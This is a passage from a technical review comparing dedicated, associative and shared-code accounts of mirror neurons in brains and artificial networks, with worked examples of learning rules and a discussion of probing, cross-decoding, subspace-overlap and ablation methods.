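In *Hebbian Learning is about contingency, not contiguity*, Keysers, Perrett and Gazzola (2014) object that Cook and colleagues describe Hebbian learning too crudely. Many connections between neurons strengthen if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaken if it fires just after. When two cells fire at unrelated times, these changes can largely cancel out, so accidental coincidences need not leave a lasting link.

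Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola use the timing of signals to explain why some mirror neurons respond to the action likely to come next. When a person reaches for a cup and grasps it, the sight of the reach takes time to pass through the visual system, so it arrives when the motor cells for the grasp are already active. Hebbian learning therefore links seeing a reach to performing a grasp. Later, when the person sees someone else reach, their motor cells for grasping become active before the other person's grasp begins.

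Weerts simulated this idea in *A computational approach towards the ontogeny of mirror neurons via Hebbian learning*. The network had one layer of motor units and one of visual units, and each unit represented one phase of an action. During training, the network performed a sequence of four phases lasting 300 milliseconds each, and the visual unit for each phase became active 200 milliseconds after the motor unit. In the test, Weerts activated only the visual units and checked whether the motor units followed the same sequence.

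The main learning rule was one that Erkki Oja introduced in 1982. If x is the activity of the sending unit, y that of the receiving unit and w the strength of the link, then

change in w = rate × (xy − αy²w).

The first term is Hebbian. The second weakens every link to an active receiving unit in proportion to the link's strength, which keeps links from growing past a limit set by α. The standard rule and two other versions of Hebbian learning failed to produce mirror responses. Links grew even when units showed only their normal background activity. Weerts then added a threshold so that weak activity no longer counted, and mirror responses appeared, but only when the threshold was high enough and the limits on excitatory and inhibitory links were right.

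Weerts takes the result as evidence that Hebbian learning is enough to explain the origin of mirror neurons, and points out that Cooper and colleagues never tested Oja's rule. But the two simulations had to explain different things. Weerts's network had to form links by observing its own actions, whereas Cooper and colleagues built the links in. Weerts's network did not have to reproduce the effects of retraining. It saw only its own actions during training, so it could not form junk associations with the unrelated actions of others.

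We can apply Oja's rule to the three training groups by hand if we assume that performing a movement sets the activity of its motor unit to 1. With α also equal to 1, the rule becomes

change in w = rate × (x − w).

The old link now weakens whenever the person performs the action without seeing it. In the finger example, this happens when they see a little finger and move their index finger. At a rate of 0.2, the old link then falls from 0.90 to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46, the same values as under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. So some Hebbian rules can weaken old links, although the plain Hebbian rule cannot.

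Under Oja's rule, the second group would also learn less than the first, because the second group's extra trials weaken the new links. But in this simplified form of the rule, each link changes independently of the other cues, so a tone that marks the extra trials makes no difference. The third group should therefore learn as little as the second, but in the experiment it learned about as much as the first. A complete simulation might give a different result, but the third group is a better test of Hebbian rules than a comparison of the first two.

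*A Hebbian learning rule gives rise to mirror neurons* (Hanuschkin, Ganguli and Hahnloser, 2013) models how a young bird sings, hears itself, and learns links from sounds to the motor activity that produced them. The learning rule takes a fading trace of the bird's recent motor activity and subtracts the motor activity predicted from all the incoming sounds together. Mathematically, this difference is a prediction error of the Rescorla–Wagner kind, although the paper describes the rule as Hebbian and says that it needs no error signals.

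In their model, what the bird learns depends on how varied its singing is. If it produces notes in a random order, each sound becomes linked to the motor activity that caused it, and the bird can then imitate any new sequence. If it always sings the same song, each sound becomes linked to motor activity that comes later in the song, because the order never changes. The learning rule is the same in both cases. This illustrates the associative account's main claim, that the correlations in experience determine which actions become linked.

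### Gradient descent

Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take a single linear unit with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and output ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If y is the target, we can define the error as

L = ½(y − ŷ)².

The slope of this error with respect to a weight is −(y − ŷ)xᵢ, so gradient descent changes the weight by

change in wᵢ = rate × (y − ŷ) × xᵢ.

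If xᵢ is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, this is exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with y as the target and ŷ as the total prediction, so everything said about that rule also applies to the unit. If the unit's only inputs are the sight of an action and a constant background, and its target is 1 when the agent performs the action and 0 otherwise, the weight on the sight input tends towards the contingency between seeing and doing.

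Some larger networks keep part of this relationship. The prediction network of Rabinowitz and colleagues also has a target, the observed agent's next action. If its final layer uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, that layer's weights change in proportion to the difference between the target and the predicted probability. This is still an error-correcting rule, but it links the network's input to another agent's next action, not to an action of its own.

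An agent trained by reward usually has no target action. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, the weight from input xᵢ to an action a with probability π(a) changes by

rate × (reward − expected reward) × (c − π(a)) × xᵢ,

where c is 1 if the agent chose action a and 0 if it chose another. If the reward is exactly what the agent expected, the weight doesn't change, however often the sight and the action have occurred together. If the reward is lower than expected, performing the action weakens the link. A deep Q-network, such as that of He and colleagues, does correct a prediction error, but what it predicts is future reward, not which action it will perform.

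The correlations also have a different source. In the 2010 experiment, the experimenters decided which movement went with which sight, whereas an agent in the kitchen game creates many of these correlations through its own choices. If it learns to fetch a bowl when its partner picks up an onion, the two actions become correlated in its experience because the response has led to reward. The correlation is then at least partly a result of learning as well as a cause of it.

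Hidden layers cause another difference, even when there is a target. Suppose each link in the finger example passes through its own hidden unit, so that its strength is the product of two weights. A new link can't start with both weights at zero, because gradient descent would then change neither. Suppose instead that both start at 0.1, giving the new link a strength of 0.01, while the old link starts at 0.9 with two equal weights. At the same rate of 0.2, the new link overtakes the old one on the ninth trial instead of the third. The old link weakens quickly at first, while the new one hardly grows. In a real network, many links share the same hidden units, so training one pairing can also strengthen or weaken others.

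The Rescorla–Wagner rule therefore does not predict how a deep network trained by reward will respond when the correlation between seeing and doing changes. Such a change should affect the agent's behaviour mainly if it alters which responses are rewarded. Even then, training could leave the representation of the partner's action unchanged and adjust only the weights that connect it to the agent's response.

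## The case for one code shared by acting and watching

The dedicated and associative accounts both assume that evolution, training or experience has to connect an agent's own actions with the actions it observes. According to the shared-code account, this connection may be unnecessary, because a network with limited capacity would use one representation for both from the start.

### The economy argument

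Suppose each of two cooks can either carry an onion or fetch a bowl. That gives four situations, and a small network can have one input for each. The network has a layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output, and each hidden unit is either on (1) or off (0).

If the network only has to track whether an onion is on its way to the pot, it doesn't matter who carries it, so one hidden unit is enough and separate units for each cook would be redundant. This unit is a mirror unit because it is on both when the network's own cook carries an onion and when its partner does.

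If each of the four situations requires a different response, one on/off unit can't distinguish them all. The network needs a second unit, and an obvious choice is one that represents who is acting. The action unit is still a mirror unit. Representing action and actor separately takes fewer units than representing every combination, and the difference grows with the number of actions. With ten actions and two actors, the network would need 20 units to represent every combination, but only 11 if it used ten action units and one actor unit.

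However, the most economical code doesn't always use mirror units. Suppose the cooks divide the work, each keeping to one job. The network's cook should then carry onions if it has just carried one or if its partner has just fetched a bowl. One unit is still enough, but it responds to carrying an onion when the network's cook acts and to fetching a bowl when its partner acts, like the "logically related" mirror neurons that Cook and colleagues describe.

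| Situation | Action unit | Actor unit | Job unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cook carries an onion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Own cook fetches a bowl | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner carries an onion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner fetches a bowl | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two of these units are enough to tell the four situations apart, so a network could use the actor unit and the job unit without a mirror unit. The action would then be harder to read, because it is "onion" when the two units match and "bowl" when they differ, and no weighted sum of the two can make that comparison. The most efficient solution therefore depends on what information the rest of the network uses. Sharing is useful where different situations require the same response, even if they involve different actions.

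The argument also depends on capacity being scarce. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for leaving units idle, so a network with a hundred spare units can represent its own and observed actions separately and perform just as well. But sharing also speeds up learning, even in large networks. If the same weights are used for both cooks' onions, what the network learns from its own onions helps with its partner's, so it needs fewer examples. Overlap should shrink as networks grow if scarcity is the reason for sharing, but depend more on how much experience the network has had of its partner if the reason is faster learning.

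### "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello

A well-known example of this economy comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white pieces and capture each other's by enclosing them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the type of network used for language models to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never saw a board, but non-linear probes could read the colour of the piece on each square from its activations. Linear probes did much worse.

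In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes succeed if they look for whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" or "theirs"). When the researchers shifted the network's activations along the direction that represents this distinction, the network predicted moves as if the piece had changed sides, so it was using the information.

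Coding pieces as "mine" or "theirs" makes the task simpler. A legal move in Othello has to enclose a line of their pieces between two of mine, and that rule is the same for Black and White. A network that represented colours would need a version of the rule for each player. Recovering a piece's colour from "mine" or "theirs" requires comparing that label with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't make that kind of comparison.

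The example concerns who owns the pieces, which is not quite the same as representing actions. The network also predicts both players' moves, so "mine" refers to a different player each turn. An agent that always controls the same cook would gain less from treating the two cooks as interchangeable.

### Frog and Toad

*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) applies the economy argument to a game with two characters. Its version, "neural economy", predicts shared representations in networks of intermediate size, because networks that are too small make too many errors and those that are too large can store each situation separately. Sharing should also depend on how much the characters need each other and how hard it is for the network to tell which character it is.

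Frog and Toad cross a strip of 32 squares that scrolls only if both keep moving. Crossing rough ground uses energy, and a character that runs out is stuck, or "in distress", until it catches a fly or the other gives it energy. The possible actions are to hop, jump for a fly, leap five squares or help. Wyrick generated about six million game states from random play, labelled each with roughly the best action for Frog, and trained small networks to predict the labels. The networks had 50 configurations, typically with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and Wyrick saved more than 3,500 copies of them during training.

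To measure mirroring, Wyrick compared each unit's average activation when neither character was in distress with its activation when only Frog was, and when only Toad was. The unit's score is the smaller of the two increases, so a unit that responds to only one character scores low. The index for a network with N units is the average score:

index = (1/N) Σ min(increase for Frog, increase for Toad).

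Wyrick examined one network in detail. It had two hidden layers of 17 units and chose the labelled action in 92 per cent of the test states. Four units in its first layer responded to distress in either character. One had an average activation of 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.039 when only Toad was, about 0.05 when only Frog was and 0.129 when both were. Two other units responded mainly to Toad's distress.

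In the second layer, a unit that favoured leaping received nearly all its positive input from the four mirror units. Two units that favoured helping received their strongest input from a unit that responded mainly to Toad. This arrangement looks much like the toy network with separate units for the action and the actor, and it makes sense for the game because Frog should help only if Toad is the one who is stuck.

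But some of the overlap may come from how the game represents distress. A hopping Frog appears in the input as 4 and a hopping Toad as 5, while either character in distress appears as 9. A unit that simply added these numbers would get 9 when both characters are hopping, 13 when only Toad is in distress, 14 when only Frog is and 18 when both are. The mirror unit's activations increase in the same order. A unit could therefore look like a mirror unit because its inputs look alike, whether or not the network is short of capacity. The experiment also doesn't directly compare own and observed actions, because distress is a condition rather than an action and the network never plays the game.

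Wyrick concludes that networks of an appropriate size develop mirror patterns, but the published examples don't isolate the effect of size. The five networks with the highest index had 9 to 15 units per layer, and the five with the lowest had 10 or 11. Most of the low-index networks had three hidden layers, while the high-index ones had one or two. The low-index networks had also learned the task less well, with losses of about 0.08, compared with less than 0.06 for the high-index ones. The low-index networks are unlikely to have stored each situation separately, since a network with three layers of 10 units has only about 1,240 weights and the game has millions of states.

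The index is hard to compare between networks because it isn't adjusted for their general level of activation. The published totals also imply that it includes the four output units, so a network scores higher if it favours the same action whichever character is in distress.

Wyrick also reports that the index peaked early in training, soon after the network became reasonably good at the task, and then declined as the network kept improving. If sharing were the best use of limited capacity here, we would expect it to last. Perhaps the network first learned that someone was in trouble and only later who it was. Wyrick inferred the circuits from the weights and did not silence any units, so we don't know how much the network's choices depended on the mirror units.

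### Alignment between separate networks

Designers can also force a network to share a code. Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks*, trained a network on what a simulated robot arm saw and did as it grasped and pushed an object. One part of the network encoded camera images and another encoded the angles of the robot's joints. During training, the network mixed the two codes in random proportions:

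R = p × R_image + (1 − p) × R_joint.

The network had to predict both the image and the joint angles at another moment from the mixture R. Because p varied between 0 and 1, it had to make both predictions even when R came almost entirely from the image or almost entirely from the joints, which pushed the two codes together.

The robot learned only from its own actions, but it could later respond to an image of a robot across the table pulling an object towards itself. Depending on visual cues, it either pulled the object towards its own body, copying the movement, or pushed it to the far side, copying the result. A shared code is evidently useful for imitation, but since the training procedure imposed it, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network would develop one on its own.

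In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for similar codes in two separately trained networks. ViCLIP recognises actions in videos, and ARP controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction such as "take the steak off the grill".

Zhu and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained two linear maps that converted their activations into lists of 1,024 numbers. The maps had to bring an observed action and a performed action close together if they had the same instruction. For an observed action u and its matching performed action e, one half of the training loss is

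−log [exp(sim(u, e)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(u, eⱼ)/τ)],

where sim measures how similar two lists are, the sum covers all the performed actions in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The other half starts from the performed action and looks for the observed one. The loss is small when the correct match is much more similar than the alternatives.

On new examples, the most similar action was the correct match more than 60 per cent of the time. This alignment appeared early in the networks' training. It was stronger for videos that the first network recognised correctly and for tasks that the robot completed.

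Limited capacity can't explain this result, because the two networks share no units and save nothing by using similar codes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the codes are similar because both networks have to model the same objects and interactions. They connect this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a common statistical model of reality. If this explanation is right, a single network might also use similar codes for its own actions and the ones it observes simply because the actions are similar.

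However, the alignment could come from the instructions rather than from a shared code for actions. The robot network received the instruction as an input, and the video network had learned to match videos with text, so both sets of activations probably contained the instruction. Zhu and colleagues also used the instructions to decide which actions matched. If two networks can distinguish the same instructions, linear maps with enough dimensions can learn to pair them up, however different the original codes are. Fitting the maps on some instructions and measuring the alignment on others would be a stricter test.

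Zhu and colleagues then trained the two networks together, adding the alignment loss to their usual losses. Across 18 kinds of task, action recognition improved from 71.6 to 74.9 per cent, and the robot's success rate from 85.3 to 88.8 per cent. The robot improved most at sorting shapes, from 49.3 to 66.7 per cent, and stacking blocks, from 56 to 72 per cent. It got slightly worse at screwing in a light bulb and sliding a block.

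The benefit depended on which actions the networks were trained to treat as the same. When Zhu and colleagues also matched actions with different instructions, such as opening the top drawer and opening the bottom drawer, recognition stayed at 71.6 per cent and the robot's success rate was 85.7 per cent, almost the same as without alignment. As in the toy network, sharing doesn't help much when the situations require different responses. The connection between seeing and doing may not have caused the improvement, because the alignment loss also trained each network to separate its activations by instruction, and the comparison networks had no equivalent training.

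### Single neurons in monkeys

If the premotor cortex uses one code for own and observed actions, a classifier trained on neural activity from a monkey's own actions should identify observed actions as accurately as one trained on activity from observed actions. Pomper, Shams and colleagues tested this prediction in area F5 (*Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons*).

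Pomper and colleagues recorded 240 neurons in two macaques as the animals acted on three identical-looking objects and as they watched a person sitting opposite do the same. The monkeys could lift one object, twist another and shift the third to the right, and a coloured light indicated which action to perform. Of the 240 neurons, 177 were mirror neurons in the loose sense. The researchers divided the main part of each trial into 12 time bins, which gave them 2,124 combinations of mirror neuron and time bin.

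In 458 of these bins, the neuron's firing rate differed between the observed actions. In only 274 of them did it also differ between the monkey's own actions, which is the minimum for a shared code. Pomper and colleagues then tested for a shared code with three criteria. The strictest required the same firing rates for own and observed actions, and 28 bins met it, about as many as expected by chance. In 84 bins, the neuron had the same most or least preferred action in both conditions. In 64, a classifier trained on the monkey's own actions could predict the observed ones better than chance. Both of these counts were higher than expected by chance, but by each criterion, at least four fifths of the 458 bins had no shared code.

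About 20 per cent of the mirror neurons had a shared code in at least one bin, but only two or three, depending on the criterion, had one whenever they distinguished between observed actions.

These results differ sharply from those of the original 1996 study, which reported matching visual and motor responses in more than 90 per cent of mirror neurons. That study recorded only whether a neuron responded to each action. A neuron that responds to both lifting and twisting would seem to match, even if it fires more for lifting when the monkey acts and more for twisting when it watches. Pomper and colleagues compared firing rates, so they could detect such differences.

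They also trained classifiers on all 177 neurons together. A classifier trained on observed actions identified other observed actions perfectly at its best moment, when the object reached its final position. A classifier trained on the monkey's own actions identified observed actions with at most 50 to 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Using only the neurons that had a shared code at each moment raised this to as much as 80 per cent. These results show partial overlap, well short of what we would expect if acting and watching used a single code.

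The seating arrangement may account for some of the difference. When the person moved the object to their right, the monkey sitting opposite saw it move to its own left. A neuron that represented the object's final position from the monkey's point of view would therefore respond differently, even if it encoded positions the same way throughout. Pomper and colleagues propose that mirror neurons represent the pursuit of a goal from the observer's viewpoint. Their data don't show whether that goal belongs to the observer or to the person acting.

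### How neurons can disagree while the population agrees

Chatzimichail and colleagues found a similar mismatch in individual neurons but more agreement across the population. The population's activity during acting and watching overlapped enough that a classifier trained on one could reliably decode the other. The overlap was greatest while the hand was moving and while it held the object. Vassilis Raos, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *Scientists just settled a decades old debate about the brains mirror neurons* that the team had expected this combination of results.

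Suppose, for example, that three neurons distinguish a precision grip from a whole-hand grip. The table gives each neuron's firing rate for the precision grip minus its rate for the whole-hand grip, in spikes per second.

| Neuron | Own action | Observed action |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +8 |
| B | +4 | −3 |
| C | +4 | −3 |

Neurons B and C reverse their preference when the monkey watches, so most of the neurons disagree. A classifier trained on the monkey's own actions would give each neuron a weight proportional to its difference in the first column, assuming the neurons are equally noisy. For observed actions, the total is

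10 × 8 + 4 × (−3) + 4 × (−3) = 56.

Neuron A's strong and consistent preference outweighs those of the other two neurons, so the total is positive and the classifier tends to choose the correct grip.

The classifier still loses information by using the wrong weights for B and C. Suppose each neuron's firing varies independently between trials with a standard deviation of 3 spikes per second, and we correct for any overall difference in firing between acting and watching. The classifier trained on the monkey's own actions would then identify 79 per cent of the observed grips, and one trained on observed actions would identify 93 per cent. So the same neurons can support cross-decoding and contain information about observed actions that a shared code misses. The two monkey studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Pomper and colleagues also found some agreement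 across the population, but they counted a code as shared only if it worked as well as a separate one.

Changes in the neural code over time can also hide agreement between acting and watching. Chatzimichail and colleagues found that the population code changed during an action, so a classifier trained on one phase did not work well on others. Suppose that when a monkey acts, a neuron prefers the precision grip by 6 spikes per second during the reach and the whole-hand grip by 4 during the hold. When the monkey watches, the preference during the reach falls to 2 and the preference during the hold stays at 4. Averaged over two phases of equal length, the neuron prefers the precision grip when the monkey acts and the whole-hand grip when it watches, although the preferred grip in each phase is the same for both.

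Neural activity during acting and watching can also match more loosely. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* reports recordings from three monkeys that manipulated four objects and watched an experimenter do the same. The way neurons varied together changed between acting and watching, but the population's activity developed over time in largely similar ways, like two paths of the same shape that run in different directions through activation space.

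A classifier trained on one path could fail on the other, even though a suitable map would align them. The rest of the brain could treat the two alike only if it had an equivalent map. Such similarity only weakly supports the economy argument, because two paths in different directions take up more activation space than one shared path.

### Human-like hands

The toy network's action unit responds equally to both cooks, but in recordings from people, the response to an observed action depends on who or what performs it. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026) describes an experiment with two people who had lost movement in all four limbs and had electrodes in their motor cortex. The experiment was part of BrainGate, a clinical trial of devices that people control with their brain activity.

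The participants watched animations in which a human hand, a human-like robot hand, a three-pronged claw or a cube performed a pinch grip or a fist-like grip. The human hand produced the strongest response, and the response declined gradually as the hands became less human-like. Both the number of active neurons and their firing rates followed this pattern.

The difference disappeared when the participants tried to make the grip themselves while watching. The researchers suggest that the signals for the attempted movement were much stronger than those for the observed one. This would fit a system in which acting and watching use some of the same neurons, but the experiment mainly compared the strength of the responses. Two actions can produce equally strong activity in the same neurons and still have different codes.

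In a further session, one participant watched moving dots and realised without being told that an abstract pattern represented a human hand. His neurons then responded more strongly to the dot patterns in general. Their response apparently depended on what he believed he was seeing as well as on the image itself, although this evidence comes from one person in an exploratory session.

Jacob Gusman, the study's lead author, concludes that observing actions activates a network that responds by degrees, rather than specialised mirror neurons. The gradual decline doesn't establish this on its own, because a specialised neuron could also respond less to a claw than to a hand. The associative account also predicts a decline, because people mostly see human hands when they move their own, and a learned link between seeing and moving a hand should carry over more strongly to things that look like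 hands.

### Silencing neurons in a simulated network

*Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* (Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues, 2026) simulates switching off mirror neurons one by one while leaving their neighbours active, which researchers can't yet do in a monkey. The study used recurrent networks with 355 units, each corresponding to a neuron recorded from premotor areas F5 or F6 or the anterior intraparietal area (AIP). In the original recordings, monkeys grasped one of three objects or held still, and watched an experimenter do the same.

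Twenty networks were trained to reproduce the recorded activity, and the correlation between simulated and real activity was 0.94 on average. Mirror units and other units had similar numbers of connections, and mirror units were no more likely to connect with each other than with other units. This counts against a separate mirror circuit, at least in the simulation, but other patterns of connections could produce the same activity, and those in the brain may be different.

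Guglielmi and colleagues then set groups of units to zero and tested how well a classifier could still decode the network's activity. When the classifier had to tell whether the monkey itself was grasping or holding still, silencing excitatory non-mirror units in F5 and F6 impaired it more than silencing excitatory mirror units. For observed actions, silencing excitatory mirror units in AIP impaired it more than silencing excitatory non-mirror units there.

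The results for AIP suggest that its mirror units matter particularly for observed actions, but a separate analysis weakens this evidence. The difference between mirror and non-mirror units changed significantly from acting to watching in F5 and F6, but not in AIP.

The classifier could also identify who was acting, even after the loss of many excitatory units of either type. Silencing inhibitory units in F5 and especially F6 impaired its performance. So the network's activity distinguished own from observed actions quite robustly, even though many units took part in both. This is compatible with a shared code for actions and a separate one for the actor, as in the toy network.

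But acting and watching did not share a code for the objects. Guglielmi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the object, and therefore the grip, from the monkey's own actions. It did no better than chance on observed actions, and a classifier trained on observed actions also failed on the monkey's own. Chatzimichail and colleagues found that classifiers could transfer between own and observed grips, so the result may depend on which neurons and periods the classifier uses. The simulation can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers trained it to copy recorded activity and gave it different input weights for acting and watching. Training did not require the networks to find an efficient way to perform and recognise actions, so any separation between the two may come from the recordings and the design.

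## Measurements that can tell the accounts apart

Chatzimichail and colleagues and Guglielmi and colleagues report conflicting results. To weigh results like these, we need to know what each test would show if a given account were true, and what else could produce the same result.

The accounts make clear predictions only if each is defined strictly. A dedicated circuit must play no part in the network's own actions. A learned link must connect two separate representations. A shared code must represent an action the same way whoever performs it, though the network may also encode who is acting. Mirror neurons that evolved for understanding others would also take part in the animal's own actions, so they would look like a shared code in most of these tests.

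### Probes and their controls

All three accounts predict that if a network responds to observed actions, a probe can read those actions from it. A successful probe therefore doesn't support one account over the others. It may not even show that the network has computed anything, because the kitchen game's input already contains both cooks' positions and what they carry, and almost any network passes some of this information on.

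*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares linear probes trained on an agent's activations with linear probes trained on its raw observations of the board. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets on an 8 × 8 grid. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and they made similar predictions about the boxes. The probes trained on activations did far better, so the activations contained information about future moves that a linear probe could not get from the board alone.

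If the partner's action is visible when the probes are applied, the baseline probe on raw observations may score as well as the probe on the network's activations, even in a network that depends on the information. The test works better a few moments later, when the action is no longer on screen and can be recovered only from the network's memory.

A baseline can also change how impressive a score looks. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) probed a language model for signs that it needed to compress its history or recall something from it. The probe scored 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline using simple facts, such as the length of the text and the number of turns, scored 0.758 and 0.549. It accounted for nearly four fifths of the probe's lead over guessing for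 compression, but less than a fifth for recall.

Other controls test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn the labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95 per cent on real labels and 80 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 15 points, because it can learn even random labels well. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with two other controls, a random compression of the activations to 64 numbers and a classifier that is given only the words of the scenario. Its probes consistently beat the shuffled labels, but in some models and layers they did not beat the word-based classifier.

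In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished spatial from logical problems at every layer because the two kinds used different words. A simpler probe, which read a single direction, pointed to layers 0 to 15 but could not single out layer 5, where changing the activations along that direction had the largest effect.

Failed probes are also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at that point in the network. For example, linear probes failed to read the colours of Othello pieces from a network that did represent them.

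### Cross-decoding

The monkey studies used cross-decoding, which trains a classifier on an animal's own actions and tests it on observed ones, or the reverse. An early example is *Testing Simulation Theory with Cross-Modal Multivariate Classification of fMRI Data* (Etzel, Gazzola and Keysers, 2008), which trained a classifier on activity in the premotor cortex to distinguish whether a person had heard a hand action or a mouth action. The same classifier could then identify which of the two the person was performing.

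Such a probe should fail under the strict dedicated account and succeed under the shared-code account. It should also succeed under the associative account if the matching actions were correlated in experience.

Suppose we train a probe to distinguish two of the network's own actions, carrying an onion and fetching a bowl, and it scores 95 per cent on new examples. We then test it, without further training, on episodes in which the partner performs the two actions equally often, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

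- **90 per cent suggests a shared code.** A learned link between matching actions would give the same score. So would an input that marks both cooks' onions with the same number, as the Frog and Toad game does with distress. In that case, cross-decoding from the raw observations would also succeed.
- **50 per cent suggests separate codes**, but only if a new probe trained on observed actions does well. If that probe also scores 50 per cent, the network may not represent the partner's action at all.
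- **10 per cent after counter-mirror training suggests a reversed link.** The probe is wrong nine times out of ten, so swapping its answers would make it right 90 per cent of the time. With 100 test episodes, guessing has a standard error of 5 points, which makes bad luck a very unlikely explanation.

The 10 per cent score is convincing only if the same network scored about 90 per cent before training with the reversed pairing, and if another network still scores about 90 per cent after equally long training without it. The score before training matters because a network can score 10 per cent without any retraining. For example, if the cooks divide the work and the network represents which job needs doing, it may represent its partner handling an onion much as it represents itself handling a bowl.

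The probe can score 50 per cent even when the network uses a shared code for its own actions and those it watches. For example, the probe might add up some activations and answer "onion" if the total is above zero. For the network's own actions, the total is +2 for an onion and −2 for a bowl. When the network watches another agent, both totals rise by 5, to +7 and +3, so the probe answers "onion" every time and is right half the time. The difference between the two actions is still 4. Subtracting each condition's average restores the original totals and the probe's accuracy.

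Researchers disagree about what successful transfer shows. Kirtay, Papadourakis and colleagues (2015), in *Neural representation in F5*, take the success rate to indicate how equivalent the two representations are. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, argue that successful transfer only rules out completely separate codes, and that researchers should also test whether accuracy drops in the new condition. When transfer succeeds, a shared code is likely if accuracy doesn't drop significantly, and the result is inconclusive if it does.

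By that rule, how we interpret our 90 per cent depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 test episodes in each condition, the drop from 95 per cent is more than four standard errors, so the result is inconclusive. With 100 episodes, the drop is not significant, so the same scores favour sharing. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than its significance.

Brain imaging also combines the activity of many neurons in each measurement, so two separate groups of neurons can produce the same overall pattern if they are mixed in the same proportions everywhere. Soto and Narasiwodeyar showed that this is a practical risk in the primary visual cortex, where cross-decoding wrongly suggested that the code for an object's position was unaffected by its orientation. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, so they avoid this problem unless they average over units.

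Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes a study in which a classifier trained on imagined actions could identify performed ones, but one trained on performed actions could not identify imagined ones. Chatzimichail and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they predicted hand movements from monkeys' neural activity. A model fitted while the monkeys watched also worked when they acted, but a model fitted while they acted failed when they watched. Activity during an animal's own action probably has extra components, and a model that relies on them fails when they are missing. Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions so that researchers can't publish only the better result.

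### Subspace overlap

Cross-decoding tests one boundary between actions. Subspace overlap compares the main directions along which activity varies when the network acts and when it watches. Researchers find these directions separately for each condition, usually with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variance they capture. They then calculate

alignment = (variance of observed activity along the own-action directions) / (variance of observed activity along its own main directions).

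An alignment of 1 means that the main directions for own actions capture as much of the variance in activity during observation as the main directions for observed actions do. In the recordings of Chatzimichail and colleagues, the ten main directions for observed actions captured 67.2 per cent of that variance and the ten for own actions captured 32.5 per cent, which gives an alignment of 0.48. The reverse alignment, which measures how well the observed-action directions capture own-action activity, is 26.7 / 65.4, or 0.41. Ten random directions among 240 neurons would capture about 4 per cent of the variance on average, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

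Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, measured the principal angles between the subspaces for acting and watching. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. It is 0° if the subspaces share a direction and 90° if they are orthogonal. In two of the three monkeys, the subspaces were hardly closer than random ones, while the third showed some overlap.

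The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Many neurons fire more during a grasp of any object. If they do this both when the monkey acts and when it watches, the subspaces overlap even though the shared activity contains no information about the grip. Zhao and Schieber measured only the activity that differed between objects. Chatzimichail and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overlap doesn't show whether the shared directions encode the same thing, and tested this separately.

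Canonical correlation analysis looks for a pair of linear maps that make the two sets of activity as similar as possible. Both studies found some agreement with this method, but it is a more lenient test. In the original activity, the 67 neurons with similar grip preferences accounted for all the transfer that Chatzimichail and colleagues found. After canonical correlation, neurons with different preferences also supported some transfer. If each of four actions is reduced to one average point in three dimensions, linear maps can almost always match the two sets of points exactly, so the evidence has to come from individual trials or from changes over time.

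The dedicated account predicts low overlap, and the other two predict high overlap, at least for actions that were correlated in experience. But low overlap does not imply separate circuits, because the same units can carry two codes in different directions.

### Ablation and double dissociation

Measuring overlap does not show whether the network uses the units involved. Suppose an experimenter silences one group of units, and the agent's responses to its partner get much worse while its own cooking barely changes. The group might be specialised for the partner's actions, or responding to a partner may just be the harder task, so that any damage affects it first.

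A double dissociation rules out task difficulty as the explanation. It requires a second group whose removal impairs the network's own actions but spares its responses to the partner. If difficulty explained the results, removing either group should impair the harder task.

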